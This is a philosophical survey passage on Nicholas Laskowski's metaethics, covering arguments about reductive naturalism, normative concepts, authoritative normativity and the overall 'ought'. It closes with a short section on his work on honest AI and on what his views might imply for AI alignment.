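Now suppose, as a stand-in for the true moral theory, that we must always maximise the balance of pleasure over pain. Whether a particular lie is wrong depends on the circumstances, but the principle doesn't. If it is true at all, it is necessarily true. It also seems absurd to say that the principle holds partly because it is Monday, or because we are in Chicago. Howard and Laskowski conclude that basic moral principles are unworldly, and argue from there:

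1. A basic moral principle is true regardless of how things are in any world.
2. The meaning of a sentence is closely connected to what would make it true. So unworldliness is part of the principle's meaning, and anyone who understands the principle can know that it is unworldly.
3. Natural facts are the ones that scientists investigate, and these concern what exists or happens in space and time.
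4. So anyone who understands the principle can know that natural facts do not make it true.
5. Reductive naturalism, on which natural facts fully explain all normative facts, is therefore false, and competence with normative concepts is enough to show it.

This argument excludes only reductions to facts in space and time, whereas Parfit wanted to exclude every reduction. But Laskowski prefers to define the natural world in terms of space and time, so the argument directly threatens his own naturalism. Howard and Laskowski add that a reductive realist who appeals to other kinds of facts may end up with a view so close to nonreductive realism that it loses whatever advantage it had.

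They leave naturalists five ways to resist the dilemma:

- Keep the close comparison with "water" and give up *a priori* knowledge of distinctively normative truths.
- Keep the comparison, but say that we know such truths *a priori* without knowing them through the meanings of words. This requires a theory of how such knowledge is possible.
- Accept that we know *a priori* that rightness is not a yellow rose, but deny that we know *a priori* that Monday doesn't explain the true moral principle.
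- Reject Fine's distinction.
- Reduce normative facts to something more than facts about who or what is where and when, and risk giving up naturalism.

A naturalist might also deny that moral principles are necessary. In *Moral Necessitism and Scientific Contingentism*, Bhogal calls their necessity the mainstream view but finds it puzzling that most philosophers who accept it think the laws of nature could have been different. If moral principles could also have been different, they do not hold regardless of how things are, and the first step of the argument fails.

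### Bedke's criticisms

Bedke first observes that nobody was tempted to explain morality by facts about Mondays or Chicago. The plausible candidates are facts about things like pleasure and pain, and it is harder to show that our concepts exclude those. Bedke grants the point for the sake of argument, but it may matter more than he allows. People might reject the claim about Monday simply because they think the day of the week is morally irrelevant, which would explain their reaction without Fine's distinction.

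A more serious criticism concerns the order of explanation. Howard and Laskowski seem to assume that moral principles help explain particular moral facts, so that the principle of utility, together with the natural facts about an execution, makes the execution wrong. Bedke points out that the particular facts might instead explain the principles. The execution would be wrong because of its natural features, denying Sally the vote would be wrong because of its own, and the principle would be true because it sums up all such facts. The principle would still rest on natural facts, but indirectly. Philosophers disagree about whether natural features alone make a particular act wrong, and it would be surprising if one side misunderstood the concept.

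Fogal and Risberg (2019), in *The Metaphysics of Moral Explanations*, defend the opposite view, that general principles help to explain particular moral facts. They think this view better explains why there can be no moral difference without a natural one. But Laskowski has since co-written a paper, listed in the online directory PhilPeople, that sketches an account much like the one Bedke describes. It is a "Humean" theory of moral laws, on which the laws summarise particular facts rather than govern them. If such a theory is right, the principle of utility is true in each world because of the acts in that world. It would then be necessary in the same way as "Socrates exists or he doesn't", and so would not be unworldly.

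Bedke also objects that grounding, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another, is not identity. Natural facts could fully ground an act's wrongness even if wrongness were a further property whose nature we could describe only in normative terms. Bedke thinks that would be closer to nonnaturalism. Now suppose that being wrong just is failing to maximise happiness. Then an act's being wrong is the same fact as its failing to maximise happiness, and no fact grounds itself. So naturalism could be true even if nothing natural grounded the normative. Laskowski can resist the first half of this objection, since he understands reduction in terms of what is fundamental. But the second half shows that the argument does not cover the many naturalists who rely on identity.

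Finally, Bedke argues that an unworldly truth can still be about a natural property. Something is luminous if and only if it radiates light. This seems true regardless of how things are in any world, yet being luminous is the same property as radiating light. The principle of utility has the same form, since it implies that an act is right if and only if it maximises happiness.

This looks like the most damaging of the criticisms, because naturalism can predict what Howard and Laskowski observe. If rightness is the property of maximising happiness, then the principle of utility relates a property to itself. It would then resemble Fine's own example of a truth that holds regardless of circumstances, that Socrates is identical to himself, and the unworldliness of moral principles would be no evidence against naturalism.

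The problem of the yellow rose remains. Bedke agrees that naturalists need a theory of meaning that lets competent speakers rule out such category mistakes, but a fairly thin description would be enough for that. The argument from Fine's distinction works, at best, against naturalists who hold that particular facts in space and time directly make basic moral principles true. A naturalist who treats particular moral facts as prior to moral principles, or who identifies rightness with a natural property, doesn't have to hold this.

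### Do normative concepts show us what they are about?

Bedke thinks that anyone who wants to use concepts alone to rule out reduction should argue from what he calls normative transparency. According to this argument, normative concepts present the properties they are about as having a nature that we can describe only in normative terms, such as "authoritative guidance". No natural property has such a nature, so no normative property is natural.

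Whether concepts alone can rule out reduction depends on whether they show us what the properties are really like. Most concepts, including WATER, don't. The best precedents come from the philosophy of mind, where some philosophers hold that seeing canary yellow reveals the nature of the colour, or that feeling pain reveals what pain is. Bedke has doubts about extending the idea to ethics, since it is most plausible for mental states and wrongness is supposed to be a property of actions. Introspection doesn't settle the matter either. Elizabeth Anscombe attended to the moral "ought" and found only a "mesmeric force" left over from an abandoned way of thinking. Horgan and Timmons concluded that we cannot tell by introspection whether moral experience even purports to be about properties in the world.

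Bedke sees more promise in an argument from explanation. Thoughts about what we ought to do seem to present something with authority over us, and transparency would explain why. Naturalists tend to answer with metaphors in which our desires "gild" or "stain" the world, but Bedke asks for a mechanism. Laskowski's hybrid view offers part of one by linking the concept WRONG to an active desire, which could explain why the thought that an act is wrong moves people. It is less clear why a desire would make the authority seem to belong to the action rather than to the person who has the desire. Bedke has proposed his own naturalistic explanation elsewhere, so he doesn't think nonnaturalists win by default.

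### How much of ethics can anyone know?

Reflection may never tell us exactly what rightness is, even if it can rule out some answers. Laskowski (2017), in *Epistemic modesty in ethics*, argues that creatures like us will never know the complete true ethical theory, which would give the exact conditions under which any possible action is obligatory.

The argument starts by testing a simple utilitarianism against cases. On this theory, people should do whatever gives them the most pleasure at the time. Suppose someone will soon be able to work in the garden (12 units of pleasure), go to the dump (8) or start painting the house (−15). They should obviously garden. But first they must prepare, and gathering the garden tools is slightly unpleasant (−1), while loading the truck for the dump is slightly pleasant (+1). On the theory, they should load the truck, but then they can't do the gardening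 that the theory will require next. A utilitarian can fix this by judging whole sequences of actions, since gathering the tools and gardening yield 11 units together, while loading the truck and going to the dump yield only 9.

Two more cases raise problems for the repaired theory. In the first, Alf's former fiancée has invited him to her wedding. It would be best for Alf to accept and behave himself, but if he accepted, he would misbehave. Intuitively he should decline, so the theory must also account for what would happen, not only what could. In the second, two people each have buttons A and B. The best result comes if both press B, the second best if both press A, and a terrible one if they press different buttons. When both press A, neither could have done better alone, yet they seem to have failed at something together. So the theory must also cover the obligations of groups.

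Each case brings out a distinction that the previous version of the theory didn't draw. Laskowski infers that there will always be morally significant features that nobody has noticed, so nobody will ever be in a position to believe the complete theory, let alone know it. Starting from general principles doesn't help, because those need refining too. Sidgwick revised his through seven editions. The examples aren't limited to utilitarianism either. Philosophers of war used to discuss only when to start a war and how to fight it, and have recently added separate questions about how to end one and what to do afterwards.

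This view still allows us some moral knowledge. If our judgements about the cases are sound, they show that several versions of utilitarianism are false. Laskowski also allows that God might know the whole theory, as might an alien that had tracked the molecules in our solar system for 150,000 years and knew how words get their reference. If the correct theory of reference is naturalistic, the alien could work out exactly which actions the word "wrong" applies to. But it is doubtful whether we would recognise the theory as true if such a being told us.

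The evidence for the thesis is inductive, and it supports a weaker conclusion better than Laskowski's. A long series of refinements shows that ethicists haven't finished, but they might still be able to, since the number of morally significant features might be large but finite. Laskowski's best evidence that they never could is that the refinements have multiplied in recent decades, when one might have expected them to become rarer.

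Suppose that the thesis is true and that to be wrong is to have some natural property. Then actions are wrong if and only if they have that property, so anyone who knew the complete reduction could work out the complete ethical theory. Since nobody will ever know that theory, nobody will ever know the reduction either.

Laskowski uses this result to defend reductive realism against what he calls the Dispensability Objection. Parfit, Enoch and others argue that if reductive realism were true, we could stop using normative concepts and deliberate in natural terms instead, which they think would plainly be a mistake. Laskowski replies that we could replace normative concepts correctly only if we knew which natural concepts to use instead. If we guessed, we might act terribly. So reductive realists can agree that people need normative concepts.

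Unlike the 2015 reply, this one doesn't depend on a hybrid view. But it explains our need for normative concepts by our ignorance, and the objectors think the need would remain if the ignorance were gone. Enoch's complaint about the blue button, for example, doesn't seem to depend on doubt about which moral theory is true. Laskowski answers that it is hard to see why it would matter if God or a superintelligent alien could do without normative concepts. The 2015 reply comes closer to satisfying the objectors, because on the hybrid view even someone who knew every natural fact would still need a desire to have a normative thought.

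Epistemic modesty also weakens the comparison with water. Chemists could tell doubters exactly what water is. If Laskowski is right, naturalists will never be able to do this for wrongness, so they can't answer the sense of incredibility by producing a complete reduction. They have to rely on partial reductions and on general arguments, such as the argument that a world containing only natural things is simpler. Their opponents can't treat the lack of a complete reduction as evidence that wrongness is irreducible, since we would lack one either way.

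## What reasons are, and what an AI system could track

Laskowski's theory of GNORW explains the just-too-different intuition in terms of how people think. *The Stuff That Matters* instead takes the intuition literally, as the claim that normative things really differ from natural ones.

Laskowski doubts that nonnaturalists could ever establish that normative facts have a feature that natural facts lack. Such a feature would show that normative facts aren't natural facts, because identical things share all their features. Suppose nonnaturalists say that normative facts motivate anyone who reflects on them. A naturalist could answer that the wrongness of stealing is the fact that everyone desires to avoid stealing, which plausibly motivates people too. To defeat naturalism altogether, nonnaturalists would need a feature that normative facts would lack on every naturalist theory, and nobody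 can check every theory.

### The number-of-things objection

Laskowski thinks the intuition yields a better argument if it concerns number. He has a reason to listen to the band ZZ Top and also a desire to listen to them. Suppose a naturalist says that the reason is identical to the desire. The objection goes:

1. If the reason is identical to the desire, they are one thing and not two.
2. If they are one thing, then either there is no reason or there is no desire.
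3. But the naturalist says that there is a reason and that there is a desire.
4. So the reason is not identical to the desire.

Laskowski finds traces of this argument in William Frankena's 1939 discussion of Moore, who took as his motto "Everything is what it is, and not another thing". Frankena replied on the naturalists' behalf that they are only saying that two words stand for the same property, not turning two properties into one. Laskowski thinks this reply concedes too much, since naturalists want to know what exists and not just what words refer to.

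Naturalists might instead say that desires constitute reasons. They have an independent motive for preferring constitution to identity. An action can be right because it maximises pleasure, but it doesn't maximise pleasure because it is right, and identity can't account for this difference because it is symmetric. Laskowski thinks the objection still applies, because if a reason is nothing over and above a desire, there still seems to be only one thing. This version of the objection needs the premise that a thing and whatever fully constitutes it are one thing. But the original argument equates being one thing with being identical, so the new premise implies that a thing is identical to whatever fully constitutes it. Naturalists who chose constitution because it is asymmetric should reject that premise.

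The second step is hard to accept even when the naturalist does mean identity. If two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, suitably arranged, are identical to a molecule of H2O, the same reasoning would imply that either the atoms or the molecule does not exist. Laskowski answers that metaphysicians disagree about whether a molecule is identical to its atoms, and that some philosophers doubt whether identity works the same way in every domain. The first answer doesn't help with examples that have nothing to do with parts. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" were two names for one man, and it doesn't follow that either Twain or Clemens did not exist. "Reason" and "desire" could similarly be two words for one thing, unless there is a further argument that they couldn't be.

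Laskowski doesn't accept the objection, but offers it as the best account of what nonnaturalists have in mind. Both of the paper's referees doubted that it captures the intuition, and the philosopher Matt Lutz told him that it might be an important worry but seemed to be a separate one. Laskowski replies that his interpretation's charity makes up for any lack of faithfulness. The referees seem to be right, because nonnaturalists have in mind a difference in kind, not just in number. Two electrons are two things, but nobody would call them "just too different".

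### Reason as stuff

Laskowski replies that the objection assumes reasons can be counted. He asks readers to imagine a world filled with a uniform liquid. Unlike ordinary water, which consists of countable molecules, this liquid has no parts that stand out from the rest. Any division of it would be arbitrary, so it seems senseless to ask whether there is one of it or many. Metaphysicians call something like this "stuff", to distinguish it from things.

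People also talk about reasons in two ways. "I have several reasons to listen to ZZ Top" seems to be about countable things, whereas "He has a lot of reason to listen to ZZ Top" seems to be about uncountable stuff. Daniel Fogal drew metaethicists' attention to the second use. On one view, a reason for an action is something that provides reason, in the uncountable sense, for it.

To show that a naturalist could accept this, Laskowski supposes that reasons are desires and that the reason they provide is motivation. He calls this package simplistic and claims only that it is coherent. It doesn't fully escape the objection, because it still includes a countable reason that is identical to a countable desire, and an opponent can ask how many things there are. A second version does better by removing countable reasons. Laskowski notes that it would be bizarre to say that someone has 163 desires.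 Perhaps minds contain only desire, an undivided stuff, and a person's reason to do something is their desire to do it.

How people talk is weak evidence for this. "Furniture" behaves grammatically like "water", but furniture includes things we can count, such as chairs. Nonnaturalists can also restate their complaint without numbers. Even in a world of pure liquid, it makes sense to ask whether the liquid in one place is the same stuff as the liquid in another. Similarly, a nonnaturalist can say that reason and desire are too different to be the same stuff. Laskowski has shown how to answer an argument about number, but his answer doesn't refute the intuition that reason and desire differ in kind.

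The same difficulty affects an advantage Laskowski claims for the view. Nonnaturalists have to explain why there can be no normative difference without a natural one, given the common assumption that distinct things have no necessary connections. He says this problem disappears for stuff, because being distinct means being two, and stuff can't be counted. But if reason and desire could be different stuff, a necessary connection between them would still need explaining.

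### Authoritative normativity

Driving drunk and moving a pawn three squares both break a rule, but only drunk driving is serious. In *Authoritative Normativity*, McPherson and Plunkett (2024) approach such contrasts by distinguishing two kinds of normativity. Any standard that an action can meet or fail to meet, even a rule of a child's treehouse club, is normative in a generic sense. Authoritative norms concern what people really ought to do.

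One of their examples is a person in a "sticky situation", where morality requires staying to help and prudence recommends taking the money and running. The person asks what they ought to do, and they don't seem to want the verdict of just one more standard. McPherson argued in 2018 that they need a standard that comes with the activity of choosing itself, much as the rules of chess come with playing chess. Tossing a coin would be arbitrary, and so would doing the moral thing just because it is moral, since that ignores the conflict with prudence. On McPherson's account, authoritative norms set the conditions for choosing non-arbitrarily.

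Howard and Laskowski (2025), in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, argue that metaethicists can do without the concept of robust normativity. They think it seems necessary only on what they call the domain view, which treats morality, prudence and etiquette as separate standpoints. Every reason can count from each standpoint, but the emphasis differs. On this view, when standpoints conflict, something has to settle the conflict, as a supreme court does when lower courts disagree.

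Howard and Laskowski prefer the subset view, on which moral and prudential reasons are different subsets of a single set of reasons. What someone morally ought to do depends only on the moral reasons, while what they ought to do all things considered depends on all the reasons. In the sticky situation, the person should do whatever the balance of all the reasons supports. They argue that this view is simpler because both sides already accept that there are reasons.

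McPherson and Plunkett object that taking everything into account doesn't confer authority. Someone could work out what the treehouse rules support in light of all the facts, including the facts about morality, and the answer would still have no authority. Howard and Laskowski reply that someone who lets moral reasons count is no longer asking only what the treehouse rules support. They also find it implausible that every fact is relevant to such a question, since nobody has to consider whether galaxies rotate to decide whether jaywalking is legal.

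In a harder version of the objection, an alternative "ought" counts every reason but weighs them differently, so that it only ever recommends wearing blue suede shoes. Howard and Laskowski answer that "What should I do?" is an ordinary question with a true answer, which only the actual balance of reasons gives, and that alternative oughts answer other questions. No one whose kitchen was on fire would tie their family to the table because some alternative to reasons favoured it. They add that the ordinary question has a special connection to being an agent that its alternatives lack.

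This brings them close to McPherson, who also uses the nature of choice to pick out the "ought" that matters. They even allow that, on the subset view, all normativity is authoritative to some degree. The remaining dispute is whether authority is a further kind of normativity or only a matter of how much reasons weigh.

Howard and Laskowski also deny that choosing well requires normative concepts. On an ancient conception of virtue, virtuous people desire good things in proportion to their goodness. Such a person might desire to stay and help if doing so benefits others. When she learns that it does, she can form an intention to stay without thinking that she ought to. Her choice isn't arbitrary, because her conflicting desires match her conflicting reasons and the stronger desire wins. This is an odd result for Laskowski, who had defended reductive realism by arguing that its supporters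 can agree that people need normative concepts. He could say that most people aren't virtuous enough to choose well without them.

Howard and Laskowski's positive argument is that authority explains nothing. Drunk driving is serious because it kills people, and adding that the deaths provide an *authoritative* reason doesn't explain anything more. They compare someone who looks for authority beyond the reasons to Gilbert Ryle's tourist, who has seen all the colleges and asks where Oxford University is. A defender of authority could reply that the rules of chess supply considerations too, and that the question was why deaths matter so much more. Howard and Laskowski would say that deaths provide much weightier reasons. If nothing further explains that difference in weight, "authority" is at best another name for it.

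Howard and Laskowski also argue that authority would be a bad thing for people to care about. Suppose that good people care most about whatever is normatively most fundamental. If authority were more fundamental than morality, good people would care more about authority than about pain or promises, which Howard and Laskowski find unacceptable. But someone could accept authority and deny that good people must care most about what is most fundamental.

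### Is there an overall "ought"?

Derek Baker agrees that nobody has made sense of a special authority, but he draws a more sceptical conclusion. In *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, he considers Plato's character Gyges, who prudentially ought to kill the king but morally ought not to. Baker points out that a claim about what Gyges ought to do *simpliciter*, or full stop, would only add a third verdict unless there were something special about it.

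Philosophers say that this ought "overrides" or "trumps" the others, and Baker asks what these metaphors mean. If they mean that Gyges ought to follow it, we need to know which "ought" that is, since prudentially he ought to follow prudence. If they mean that it determines what Gyges will do, the claim is no longer about what he ought to do, and a strong enough desire could also determine what he does.

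Baker grants that the subset view avoids this dilemma but thinks its consequences are unacceptable. If reasons of etiquette are not in the single stock, the view doesn't explain why the overall ought has more authority than etiquette, since etiquette isn't based on a selection from that stock. If they are in it, so are the reasons supplied by every other social convention, including Omertà, the Mafia's code of silence. A mafioso would then have a genuine reason to torture an informer to death, even if he had come to hate the Mafia.

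Howard and Laskowski accept that etiquette provides genuine reasons but hold that these are much weaker than moral ones, just as a cent is worth much less than a dollar though both are money. They also argue that a large enough difference in amount can look like a difference in kind, since winning the lottery changes someone's life but winning at a local bingo night doesn't. They say that Omertà gives reasons only to mafiosi who accept the code, so a disillusioned mafioso has no such reason, and moral reasons defeat whatever reason a loyal one has.

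On this view, the loyal mafioso still has a genuine, if weak, reason to torture someone, which many people will find hard to believe. Howard and Laskowski also say that moral reasons are reasons for everyone, but they don't explain why morality gives reasons to people who reject it when Omertà doesn't. Defenders of authority may take this as support for their view, but they would have to show that authority explains the difference any better.

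Baker's view also has a drawback. He thinks people resolve conflicts between morality and self-interest by taking sides, much as they support a hockey team, and that no philosophical truth can show they chose the right side. In an example from Judith Jarvis Thomson, Alfred learns that taking a medicine would be good for him but unpleasant, because it tastes foul. He can still sensibly ask, "But ought I take it?" Baker suggests that Alfred wants to hear some ought-claim that will move him to act. The subset view allows the more natural interpretation that Alfred wants to know whether the benefit outweighs the unpleasantness.

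Brown's *On Scepticism About Ought Simpliciter* (2023) defends the overall ought differently. On Brown's account, people are committed to an action only by judging that they ought simpliciter to do it, not by judging that a particular standpoint requires it. This defence distinguishes the overall ought by its role in deliberation, so it may not require Omertà to provide reasons of the same kind as morality.

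Laskowski lists a paper of his own, "Skepticism About Ought Simpliciter Skepticism", as forthcoming in *Inquiry*. The title suggests that he opposes Baker's position, as the chapter with Howard does. On the subset view, he can consistently reject authoritative normativity and keep an overall ought, because the overall ought is simply the one that takes every reason into account. Baker, by contrast, thinks we must accept both or reject both. If the subset view is false, Laskowski will have to either accept authority or agree with Baker.

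Doing without authority also helps reductive realists, because they would then have to explain only reasons and their weights. But it doesn't explain why moral thoughts seem to present something that has authority over us, which was Bedke's challenge to naturalists.

### Artificial intelligence

In his papers defending reductive realism, Laskowski draws no conclusions about AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the right goals or values. The closest link is his plan, described in the Center for AI Safety's *Nicholas Laskowski*, to study the assumptions about morality behind technical attempts to give AI a moral conscience. He held a fellowship at the center in 2023. In March 2024 he also commented on Pamela Robinson's paper "The Hard Problem of Value Alignment" at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association.

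His main work on AI is the chapter "Honest AI" (2025), which responds to objections from Evans and colleagues. In *Truthful AI* (2021), they call a system truthful if its statements match the world and honest if its statements match its beliefs. According to *Book Chapter*, a summary from the MINT lab, where he is an affiliate, Laskowski argues that chatbots should be honest and not merely truthful, and connects honesty with vindicating people's expectations. One of his reasons, according to a University of Maryland profile, is that criminals could use a truthful chatbot to win a victim's trust. The chapter also proposes an approach to alignment inspired by ideal observer theories, which explain morality in terms of the responses of an idealised, well-informed observer.

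The following implications for AI are inferred from Laskowski's metaethics, and he has not argued for them himself. If wrongness is a natural property, an AI system could in principle detect it. On the hybrid view, a system that had GNORW but no desire to avoid gnorw actions would lack the concept WRONG, and detecting wrongness would not motivate it to avoid wrong actions. If Howard and Laskowski are right about virtuous people, a system whose desires matched its reasons could act well without any normative concepts. People would struggle to confirm that a system was tracking wrongness in every case, since on Laskowski's view they will never know the complete moral theory.
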